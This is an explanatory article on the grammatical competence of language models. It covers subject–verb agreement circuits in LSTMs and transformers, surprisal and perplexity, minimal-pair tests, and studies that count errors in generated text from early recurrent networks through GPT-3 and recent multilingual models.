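# Syntactic competence in language models: early errors, tests such as SyntaxGym, and the modelling of intentions

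## What counts as a syntax error in a language model

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", as Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Syntax is the part of grammar that contains the rules for how words combine into sentences, and a model has syntactic competence to the degree that its probabilities follow them. Early neural language models often broke these rules. Current ones seldom do in ordinary prose, so researchers use specially built sentences to find the remaining weaknesses, for instance on SyntaxGym, a platform for running grammar tests on models. The results interest linguists, who want to know how much grammar a learner can pick up from text alone. They also bear on Jacob Andreas's 2022 claim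 that a model needs better syntax than early systems had before it can infer a writer's finer intentions.

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. At the start of training, its predictions are no better than chance. The training program compares the probabilities the model assigned with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody labels the nouns or points out ungrammatical sentences. A model that has had this training but no later training to follow instructions is called a base model. To produce text, a program picks a token from the model's probability distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

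### From the subject to the verb

In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the choice between "are" and "is" depends on "keys", but "cabinet" comes between the subject and the verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) calls such a noun an attractor if it is opposite in number to the subject. The paper also points out that any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so older models that looked only at the last few words could not handle agreement in general.

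According to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a mechanism for agreement must register the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position, and favour the matching verb form there. The two main designs of neural language model differ mostly in how they carry the number to that position.

The older design is the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, a recurrent network that reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size running state. The state is made up of cells, and at each word *t* every cell follows two rules:

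$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the cell's content, $\tilde{C}_t$ is candidate new content, and $h_t$ is the cell's output. The three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old content stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. To carry the plural from "keys" past "to the cabinet", a cell should clear its old content at "keys" and store the plural. It should then hold $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0 for three words, so that "cabinet" cannot overwrite the plural, and open its output gate just before the verb.

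In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found two cells that behave almost exactly like this in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. One stores plural number and the other singular. When they fixed the plural cell at zero, the model's accuracy on sentences such as *The boys near the car greet the guy* fell from 92% to 48%, which is about chance. Other cells stored only the number of the latest noun, which works when the subject comes right before the verb but gives the wrong answer after an attractor.

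Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every token and use attention to draw directly on other tokens in the context. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes how attention works. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys of the tokens so far to get a score for each, and blends their values in proportion to the scores. The subject's grammatical number can therefore stay at the subject's position until the model needs it, without being passed along by the words in between.

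Yao and colleagues traced this route in Pythia-1b, an open transformer with 16 layers and eight attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism) in each. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plurals, a single head in layer 13 moves the signal to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons at that word adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. The researchers ran the same sentence with the subject's number switched and copied the activity of these parts into the original run. This shifted the model's preference between the two verb forms 83% as far as changing the subject itself does. Inside the head, the signal runs along one dimension, much as Ferrando and Costa-jussà had found in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) for one of Google's Gemma models.

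The Pythia neurons code number slightly differently from the LSTM, which had one cell for singular and one for plural. They respond to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that are not nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar asymmetry in a smaller Pythia model, where changing the "plural" features had a stronger effect on the verb than changing the "singular" ones. The model seems to treat singular roughly as the default when nothing signals a plural.

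Even with direct access to the subject, a model can get agreement wrong if its attention falls on the wrong noun. At the end of training, Pythia-1b was correct on both the singular and the plural version of a sentence in 94.8% of Yao and colleagues' test pairs. Its errors were in sentences with an attractor.

### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the words, each given the words before it. Such products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

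$$\log_2 P(w_1 \dots w_N) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

The surprisal of a word is its negative log probability in context, $S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$. The base-2 logarithm gives surprisal in bits, and each extra bit means the word was half as probable. Surprisal also predicts how much difficulty human readers have with a word.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a whole text, and lower is better. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

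$$\mathrm{PPL} = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

which is the same as 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among eight equally likely words.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities (invented here, to keep the sums easy) to *The keys are here* and *The keys is here*:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal | Word | Probability | Surprisal |
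|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 bits | The | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| keys | 1/128 | 7 bits | keys | 1/128 | 7 bits |
| are | 1/2 | 1 bit | is | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| here | 1/4 | 2 bits | here | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Sentence | 1/4,096 | 12 bits | Sentence | 1/65,536 | 16 bits |

The log probabilities are −12 and −16, so the model assigns the correct sentence 16 times the probability of the incorrect one. The perplexities are 2^(12/4) = 8 and 2^(16/4) = 16. The whole difference comes from the verb, although the least expected word in either sentence is "keys", which is correct. In a text of realistic length, a single verb would hardly change the average, so a model could get difficult agreement wrong quite often without raising its perplexity much.

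### Ungrammatical, implausible and improbable

The standard illustration comes from Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*:

> Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
>
> \*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but any speaker of English recognises the first as a sentence. (An asterisk marks an ungrammatical string.) Speakers read the first with normal sentence intonation and remember it fairly easily, but they read the second like a list of unrelated words. A sentence can therefore be grammatical without being meaningful, true or plausible, so a model that writes about sleeping ideas has not made a syntax error.

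Chomsky went on to argue that grammatical cannot mean probable either. Neither string, he assumed, had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from it. This step fails for the example he chose. It assumes that unseen sequences all get probability zero, and Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, showed how little it takes to avoid that. His model predicted each word from the one before it by way of 16 word classes learned from newspaper text, and it made the grammatical string about 200,000 times as probable as its reverse. Sprouse et al. put the ratio at only about 38, from the probabilities of three-word sequences, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) reports that most language models rank the pair the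 same way. (The example has since become so famous that a recent model's liking for the first string would prove very little.)

His broader point still holds. He wrote that if one ranked all strings of a given length by probability, the grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. This is true of language models, which give every string a probability above zero that depends on its subject matter as well as its form. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave a lower probability to the correct *The moons emerge* than to the incorrect *The moon emerge*, because people mostly write about one moon.

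Because a low probability is not in itself a sign that a model treats a string as ungrammatical, researchers use minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one controlled respect. If both sentences express nearly the same message in nearly the same words, topic, length and rare vocabulary affect their probabilities about equally, and the difference in probability comes mainly from the grammar. *The keys are here* and *The keys is here* form such a pair. *The moons emerge* and *The moon emerge* do not, because the second reads most naturally as a faulty statement about one moon.

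### The constructions that tests use

Tests focus on constructions in which the right word depends on the structure of the sentence and relying on nearby words tends to fail. Most of the examples below come from the test materials of Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, and some of these are shortened.

The most studied syntax error is in subject–verb agreement with an attractor. *The farmer near the clerks knows many people* is correct, but \**The farmer near the clerks know many people* is not, because the verb has to match "farmer", not "clerks".

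**Reflexive pronouns** (*herself*, *themselves*) must match the noun phrase they refer to, and that phrase must be in the right structural position. *The authors next to the senator hurt themselves* is grammatical, but \**The authors next to the senator hurt herself* is not. Although *the senator* is nearer to the pronoun, it is part of the phrase describing the authors, so *herself* cannot refer to it.

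**Negative polarity items** are words such as *any* and *ever* that, in their most common uses, need a licensor, typically a negation. The licensor must be in the right structural position, not just earlier in the sentence. *No managers that respected the guard have had any luck* is grammatical because "no" belongs to the main subject and its influence covers the rest of the sentence. *The managers that respected no guard have had any luck* is ungrammatical because the influence of "no" ends with the clause describing the managers.

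**Filler–gap dependencies** link a phrase such as *what* or *who* (the filler) to an empty position later in the sentence (the gap), where a noun phrase would normally go. In *I know what our uncle grabbed in front of the guests*, the gap comes after "grabbed". Filling it gives the ungrammatical \**I know what our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests*. A model has to expect a gap when there is a filler, and only then. The filler can be several clauses away, but some structures, known as **islands**, block the link. Relative clauses are islands, so *What did you say that the man bought?* is grammatical but \**What did you meet the man who bought?* is not, even though its meaning is easy to guess.

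The remaining two constructions need some care, because their pairs do not set a grammatical sentence against an ungrammatical one.

A **garden-path sentence** is grammatical but at first misleads the reader about its structure. In *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*, "kicked" looks like the main verb until "found" appears. The comparison sentence, *The child who was kicked in the chaos found her way back home*, prevents the misreading. A model that forms expectations about structure as people do should show higher surprisal at "found" in the first sentence than in the second, even though the word is correct in both.

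**Centre embedding** puts one clause in the middle of another, so the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, as in *The painting that the artist painted deteriorated*. The test compares this with *The painting that the artist deteriorated painted*, which has a possible structure but an implausible meaning, since the artist deteriorates a painting and the painting paints. Because the test relies on implausibility to check whether the model has matched each verb with its subject, a failure could also come from weak knowledge of what artists and paintings do.

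### Writing an error and preferring one

A language model can make a syntax error by writing an ungrammatical sentence or by giving an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than its correct counterpart. In the second case, the model is said to prefer the error.

A model that passes the comparison can still produce errors. The invented model in the table passes because it gives "are" 16 times the probability of "is". But a program that samples words according to the model's probabilities will still write "is" after *The keys* about once in 32 times. A program that always takes the most probable word will never write "is" there. A model may also fail the comparison by giving the wrong verb a higher probability after three attractors, yet hardly ever produce a sentence with that many attractors.

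Grammatical output is weaker evidence of syntactic competence than it seems. Millière observes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, but that they could in principle manage this by matching common patterns from their training text. Solinsky and Pakhomov take the rarity of errors, even in small models, as a sign that these models learn something like a complete syntax of the language. By contrast, *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that models still appear to struggle with agreement in complex structures, which people also find hard.

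Researchers can test a model's preferences systematically because they choose both sentences, know in advance which is correct, and can test any model on the same contrast as often as needed. In free writing, the model may never produce a difficult construction, and when it produces an odd sentence, there is often no single correct version to compare it with.

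## Errors in the text that models wrote

When neural language models began writing whole paragraphs, researchers judged their grammar mostly by reading the output. The samples they published between 2011 and 2017 are full of errors that would be surprising in English prose from a current model. In later studies, researchers paid readers to mark errors in large numbers of generated paragraphs. This produced error rates, although the rates also depend heavily on factors other than the model's grammar.

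### Samples from recurrent networks

The best-known early samples come from networks that generated text one character at a time and so had to learn spelling as well as syntax. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained three recurrent networks that were not LSTMs, one each on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and machine-learning papers. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs on texts that ranged from a million characters of Paul Graham's essays about startups to 474 megabytes of Linux source code. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews.

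Much the same faults turn up in all three:

| Fault | Fragment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "the free speech are much related" | Sutskever and colleagues, Wikipedia |
| Agreement | "any man who love Chess" | Radford and colleagues, reviews |
| Missing subject | "In the show's agreement unanimously resurfaced." | Sutskever and colleagues, Wikipedia |
| Doubled verb | "I will make did behold your worship" | Karpathy, Shakespeare |
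| *If*-clause with no main clause | "And if you have to act the big company too." | Karpathy, Graham's essays |
| Pronoun that refers to nobody | "the good boy for when to remove her bigger" | Sutskever and colleagues, Wikipedia |
| Invented word | "I stronge to get them for every one I know" | Radford and colleagues, reviews |

The agreement errors are surprisingly basic. In "the free speech are", nothing stands between the subject and the verb, and in "any man who love" only "who" does, so correct agreement doesn't require tracking words over a long distance. But sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word, so these errors don't prove that the networks gave the wrong form a higher probability than the right one. If the wrong form has a one-in-thirty chance at every verb, more than a quarter of paragraphs with ten verbs will contain an agreement error. The wrong word then stays in the context,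 and the network continues from text unlike most of its training data.

Errors are easy to identify in Karpathy's samples of computer code because formal languages leave little room for argument about what counts as one. An LSTM trained on a geometry textbook written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, opened a proof but closed it as a lemma, and started a numbered list that it never ended. The network trained on Linux code used undeclared variables and returned values from functions declared to return nothing. Karpathy attributed such mistakes to distance, saying that by the end of the proof the network had lost the information about what it had opened. He noticed that they became rarer in larger and better models.

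These errors probably depend on how much information a network must store as well as on distance. Karpathy's networks mostly closed their brackets correctly, and Sutskever and colleagues' networks balanced parentheses over about 30 characters. An open bracket is only one fact to store, but a program may declare a dozen variables, each with its own spelling, and the network has to store them all in a fixed-size state without mixing them up.

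Karpathy also printed samples from an LSTM at different points in its training on *War and Peace*. After 100 rounds of training, the output was a jumble of letters with spaces. By round 500 the network could spell short words such as "we" and "his", and by round 2,000 it mostly wrote real words, with quotation marks and names in sensible places. The syntax was still poor ("Pierre aking his soul came to the packs"), and patterns that span several words were the last to appear.

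How serious these errors seem depends on what one expects. Sutskever and colleagues called their text "mostly grammatical", and Radford and colleagues wrote that samples from their review model "often include valid sentences". Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, wrote that the same model "made significant syntactic errors". Both descriptions of the reviews are fair, since some sentences read naturally ("A waste of time and money") and others become ungrammatical halfway through.

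Printed samples are also a poor basis for an estimate. Sutskever and colleagues ran their Wikipedia network fewer than ten times and chose the "most intriguing" result to print, which was not necessarily the most grammatical. Radford and colleagues printed random samples, but generated them while holding one of the network's cells, which tracks whether a review is favourable, at a fixed extreme value. The network would seldom have been in that state during training, so the intervention may have caused some of the errors.

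Other errors come from the training text. One generated review praises a hammock that "holds it's shape", a spelling that many human reviewers use. A model that predicts reviews accurately should sometimes write it too.

Sutskever and colleagues ran one test that avoids the selection problem. They took 500 random eleven-word passages from *Anna Karenina*, kept the first two and last two words in place, and scrambled the seven in between. The Wikipedia network then scored all 5,040 possible orders. It gave the highest probability to the original order for 34% of the passages, against 27% for the best comparable model that was not a neural network. Random guessing would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts. The network had therefore learned a lot about word order, more than its printed samples suggest, and some of its wrong answers may also have been good English.

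### Readers mark errors in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Andreas adds that newer models rarely make errors like those in the reviews, and he cites the paper that introduced SyntaxGym. But SyntaxGym measures surprisal in prepared sentences, not errors in text that a model writes. More direct evidence comes from people who read generated text and mark its faults.

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) is the largest early study of this kind, and it introduced a marking scheme called Scarecrow. The study gave several models the first sentences of news articles from January 2020, and the models continued each one for a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. It used two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3, and Grover, a model with the same design as GPT-2 but trained on news. The original human paragraphs served as a comparison.

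Ten trained crowd workers read each paragraph without knowing who or what had written it. They highlighted every problem, gave it one of ten labels and explained it. The study covered 1,308 paragraphs and collected 41,862 marks.

One of the labels was "Grammar and Usage", for missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words. It covers more than syntax. For instance, the training examples include a sentence about "the positive emoticons in cats", which should say "emotions" but has no syntactic error. The researchers did not divide the label further because large models made relatively few errors of syntax and word choice. Most of their scheme covers other errors, such as self-contradiction and going off topic.

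Grammar errors were still fairly common in GPT-3's text. In random samples of 50 paragraphs, each sample with about 500 readings in total, readers marked grammar or usage errors 126 times on average. That is about one error for every four paragraphs a reader read, not counting the mildest errors. Among outright errors, only departures from the prompt were more frequent.

Between the larger GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, the number of grammar errors that readers marked kept falling, but the share of the text that those marks covered stopped declining. The number seems the better measure for syntax, because a wrong verb form is one error however many words the reader highlights around it.

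The readers often disagreed about what was wrong. Of the words marked for grammar or usage, only 30% got that mark from more than one of the ten readers. Dou and colleagues concluded that a single reader misses many errors but is usually right about the ones they mark.

Error counts are less reliable when the text is well written. With the best settings that the researchers tried, GPT-3's text received about as many error marks as the human journalists' text, which had more marks for grammar. One of the researchers then judged whether 160 of these marks were justified. After setting aside stray links and other debris from web pages, the researchers estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were real errors, against 9% for the human text. The similar totals had come mostly from false alarms. Any study that counts errors in good prose needs a check of this kind, preferably by somebody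 who does not know which text is which.

A low error rate would also mean little if a model had copied its sentences. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) used a set of analyses called RAVEN to find out which word sequences and sentence structures in generated text were absent from the training text. The structures of the models' whole sentences were at least as novel as those in human text, although the models occasionally copied very long passages. The researchers then examined GPT-2's novel material by hand and found that its new words and sentences were usually well formed, with problems of meaning more of a concern. Copying therefore cannot account for most of GPT-2's grammatical sentences. It is harder to rule out the possibility, raised by Millière, that a model fits new words into common patterns.

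### One model, many error rates

The best settings for GPT-3 made such a difference because the rule that picks words from a model's probabilities can allow more or fewer unlikely words.

The most familiar setting is the temperature, $T$. The program raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P_T(w) \propto P(w)^{1/T}$$

In the invented model from the previous section, "are" is 16 times as probable as "is" after *The keys*. At a temperature of 0.5 this ratio becomes 16², or 256 to 1, and at a temperature of 2 it shrinks to the square root of 16, or 4 to 1. So when the program writes one of these two verbs, it chooses the wrong one about once in 257 times at the low temperature and once in 5 at the high one, even though the model's knowledge of agreement is the same in both cases.

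This might suggest that researchers should always use a very low temperature, but that causes a different problem. Karpathy set the temperature close to zero for the network trained on Graham's essays, and it wrote "they were all the same thing that was a startup" over and over. A common remedy is a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score $\ell(w)$, the number from which the model computes its probability, by an amount proportional to the count $c(w)$ of its earlier appearances:

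$$\ell(w) \leftarrow \ell(w) - \alpha\, c(w)$$

Dou and colleagues tested GPT-3 with 14 combinations of temperature, penalty and top-*p*, a setting that restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. When GPT-3 always took the most probable token, with no penalty, its text had more errors overall than that of the larger GPT-2. Adding the full penalty gave the fewest errors of any combination. One setting can therefore affect the number of errors more than a hundredfold increase in parameters. The totals cover all kinds of error, and repetition accounts for part of the difference, so they do not measure how far grammar alone changed.

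Dou and colleagues therefore gave every model the same settings in their main comparison. An error rate is hard to compare with others if it is published without the model's settings.

### Current models

Few researchers have counted grammatical errors in what the models of 2025 and 2026 write, and a raw rate for English is especially hard to find. *JuICE* (2026) comes fairly close to providing one. Its 44 native speakers marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. English responses about the United States contained relatively few linguistic errors. In Bengali, 59.9% of the marked errors were linguistic.

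Neither result is a natural error rate, because the researchers had first told another model to remove grammatical errors from every response so that such errors would not dominate the marks. That model either failed to remove the Bengali mistakes or introduced them itself.

Better numbers exist for some smaller languages. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025), in *Localizing AI*, put ten open-ended questions to several models in Lithuanian and Latvian. Native speakers with training in linguistics then counted the errors in the answers. The table gives errors per 100 words:

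| Model | Grammar, Lithuanian | Grammar, Latvian | Invented words, Lithuanian | Invented words, Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 1.52 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 2.36 | 4.10 | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 8.01 | 11.88 | 4.28 | 3.87 |

Here "grammar" means words with the wrong form or ending. The linguists counted words in badly built sentences separately. All three models date from 2024. The samples are tiny, and GPT-4o wrote only 320 words of Lithuanian, so its rate of 0.94 comes from three words. The researchers also ran the open models in a compressed form that reduces quality somewhat, particularly for Llama. But the gap between GPT-4o and the small Llama model is too wide to be due to chance, even with only ten questions. Invented words, a typical fault of the early character-level networks, were evidently still common in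 2024 in languages with little training text.

The fewest errors in Lithuanian came from two versions of Llama 2, an older model, that a Lithuanian company had trained further on the language. They made about one error of any kind per 100 words, compared with 3.4 for GPT-4o, and invented no words, but they got at least half of the answers wrong. Good grammar in a particular language seems to depend heavily on how much text in that language a model was trained on, and a model can write grammatically while answering questions much less accurately than other models.

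A later study that Bergmanis and Pinnis also worked on supports this. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 34 European languages, giving extra weight to the smaller languages. For some of these languages, human evaluators found up to ten times fewer errors per 100 words in its text than in Gemma 2's. The difference is large, though the result calls for some caution because the researchers were testing their own model.

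On MultiBLiMP, a multilingual test of minimal pairs, the new model chose the grammatical sentence 99.0% of the time, while its three rivals, including Gemma 2, scored between 95% and 97%. So models with nearly equal scores on such a test can differ greatly in how much bad grammar they write.

Bergmanis and colleagues also repeat the earlier study's claim that mainstream models such as Llama 3 make an error in about one word in six. That rate fits only the small, compressed Llama model. The version with 70 billion parameters made an error in about one word in thirteen in Lithuanian and one in nine in Latvian, which is still a lot.

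Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) reports "form errors" in 41% of the continuations that one small model wrote. But the evaluators also found many form errors in the human texts, mostly in punctuation and none in grammar or spelling. Most of the generated texts were grammatical.

Such studies are rare partly because they need patient readers who know the language well. Using a model to count the errors would be cheaper, but models miss too many. In *JuICE*, no model found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked, cultural and linguistic combined. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well more than 50 models could spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. The best reached a correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models' usual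 mistake was to accept a bad sentence. Linguists had picked the items because current models found them hard, so everyday errors should be easier to catch, but a model's count would probably still be too low.

Even a perfect count of the errors in a model's text would miss errors in constructions that the model hardly ever writes. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters does no better than chance on some types of minimal pair. In one type, the model must tell questions such as *Who did Anna's praising the teacher annoy?* from ungrammatical ones such as \**Who did Anna's praising annoy the teacher?* Hardly anyone writes either kind of question, so a reader could go through thousands of pages of the model's prose without finding the error.

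## Agreement tests on sentences taken from corpora

Difficult cases of agreement are rare, but a program can search a million sentences for them, as Linzen and colleagues did with Wikipedia in 2016. They concluded that an LSTM can learn agreement, but that predicting the next word is not enough to teach it the hard cases. In 2018 two groups showed that better-trained LSTMs do learn most of the hard cases by predicting the next word. It was harder to establish how the models arrived at the right answers.

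### The Wikipedia test

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million sentences with a present-tense verb and cut each one off just before the verb. They trained an LSTM to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural. After *The keys to the cabinet*, for example, the answer is "plural". The answer comes from the verb in the original sentence, so nobody had to mark the subject. The researchers trained on only 9% of the sentences and kept 90% for testing, to have enough examples of rare constructions.

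This LSTM had only 50 units and was not a language model. It was trained only to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and it received the correct answer for every training sentence, so the test showed what the LSTM design could do under favourable conditions.

The LSTM got 0.83% of the test sentences wrong. When no noun came between subject and verb, the error rate hardly rose even with 15 words between them. Attractors mattered much more. If the last noun before the verb had the same number as the subject, the LSTM made errors in 0.7% of sentences with singular subjects and 1.4% of those with plural subjects. If that noun was an attractor, differing in number from the subject, the rates were 6.5% and 5.4%. With four attractors, the error rate was 17.6%.

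Relative clauses were harder still. In sentences with exactly one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause and 9.9% with one that began with a word such as "that". It reached 25% when no such word marked the start of the clause, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill*, where "article" is the subject of "lists".

The LSTM evidently relied on small words like "that" to follow sentence structure. One of its units kept track of "toys" in *The toys of the boy*, but in *The toys that the boy* it reset at "that" and switched to "boy", whose verb comes next. In a longer clause, such as *The houses that the man from the office across the street*, the effect of "that" faded and the LSTM wrongly predicted a plural verb.

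### Why the overall error rate is misleading

An error rate of 0.83% sounds like near mastery, but it depends mostly on easy sentences. If a share $s_k$ of the test sentences has $k$ attractors, and a model gets a fraction $e_k$ of these wrong, its overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_k s_k\,e_k$$

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, give the number of test sentences for each count of attractors:

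| Attractors | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,330 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 52,599 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 9,380 | 0.77% |
| 3 | 2,051 | 0.17% |
| 4 | 561 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 159 | 0.01% |

A model could fail on every sentence with an attractor and still have an overall error rate of 5.3%. Failing on all 561 sentences with four attractors would add less than 0.05 percentage points to that overall rate.

Linzen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two LSTMs that received only the nouns before the verb, in their original order. One received common nouns, and the other also received names and pronouns. Neither had the prepositions, verbs and other words that reveal how the nouns are related, yet their overall error rates were 4.2% and 4.5%. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, these rates rose to 46.4% and 40%. With four attractors, the error rate was as high as 84%. The full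 LSTM made far fewer errors on these kinds of sentence, so it must have got useful information about structure from the other words.

### The language models fail

The researchers then trained a language model, an LSTM of the same size, on the same sentences but without labels for number. They tested it by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of the verb in the original sentence, such as *writes* and *write*.

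The model's overall error rate was 6.78%, higher than that of the LSTMs that saw only nouns, although those had been trained to predict number. It got about a third of the sentences wrong with one attractor and about 70% wrong with four. The latter is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, so the attractors were pulling the model towards the wrong answer.

Perhaps 50 units were too few for a model that also had to predict every other word. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a model by Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google, then among the best in the world, on 500 sentences for each number of attractors. It had 1.04 billion parameters and had learned from a billion words. With one attractor it got 28.5% wrong, hardly better than the small model's 32.6% on the same sentences. With four attractors it did worse than if it had always chosen the singular, with an error rate of about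 45% according to Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*.

Linzen and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the training task was the problem. Google's model was trained on several hundred times as much text as the supervised LSTM, so a lack of text seemed unlikely to be the cause. They recommended adding direct training on grammar where agreement was important.

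### Larger and better-tuned LSTMs succeed

Kuncoro and colleagues repeated the test with larger, carefully tuned LSTM language models trained on the same Wikipedia sentences. The table compares their error rates with those from 2016. Most of the figures come from Jia's (2019) summary in a Stanford blog post with the same title as the paper.

| Model | One attractor | Four attractors |
|---|---|---|
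| Supervised LSTM, 50 units (2016) | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| LSTM language model, 50 units (2016) | 33% | 70% |
| Google's LSTM language model (2016) | 28.5% | about 45% |
| LSTM language model, 350 units (2018) | 3.0% | 13.8% |
| Character-level LSTM language model (2018) | 6% | 27.8% |

The model with 350 units made slightly fewer errors than the small supervised LSTM. This refutes the 2016 claim that next-word prediction cannot teach an LSTM these dependencies. The character-level model reads one letter at a time, like the networks behind the early samples. It did worse on sentences with many attractors, probably because the subject is then hundreds of steps from the verb rather than dozens.

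Google's model was much larger than any of these, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Kuncoro and colleagues also point to the type of text and the training settings, but nobody has fully explained why the Google model did so badly.

Increasing the LSTM from 50 to 150 units greatly reduced the agreement errors but improved perplexity by only about 10%, as expected given how rare attractors are.

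Kuncoro and colleagues also found a weakness in the test. In about 80% of the sentences with several attractors, the subject is the first noun, so a model could do well by remembering the first noun without identifying the subject. The LSTM did worse on sentences that did not follow this pattern, which shows that part of its success had come from the shortcut.

Recurrent neural network grammars have phrase structure built into their design. They combine the words of each finished phrase into one unit before going on, and they made about half as many errors as the LSTM on sentences with four or five attractors, although their perplexity was slightly worse. Training an ordinary LSTM on text with the same phrase structure marked by brackets did not help, so the grammars' advantage must come from how they use the structure.

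### Agreement in nonsense sentences

A model can also use word meanings as a shortcut. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, it can choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without identifying the subject. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues removed this clue in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The second verb must still be singular, but the meaning no longer helps a model choose the right form.

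The researchers did this in four languages, with nine nonsense versions of each original. At least three words came between the two words that had to agree. They then tested LSTM language models trained on Wikipedia text in each language. For comparison, they also tested a simple model based on counts of sequences of up to five words. The table shows how often each model gave the correct form the higher probability:

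| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

Meaning evidently helped the LSTMs, but they got agreement right in most sentences without it. Common word sequences cannot explain this success, because the five-word model was close to chance in three of the languages.

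The models probably depend on meaning less than their fall in accuracy on nonsense suggests. Italian speakers who took the same test fell from 94.5% to 88.4%, almost as large a drop as the LSTM's. Some of the nonsense sentences are ambiguous. In one, the Italian for "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", both the people and the model made "pedestrian" agree with "rules". That is grammatical, but it counted as an error because the adjective in the original sentence described the first noun.

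The English figures are the least reliable because they come from only 41 original sentences and two constructions. Some of the sentences also have two acceptable answers. After *if you have any questions or*, the original has the verb "need", but the noun "needs" is also possible.

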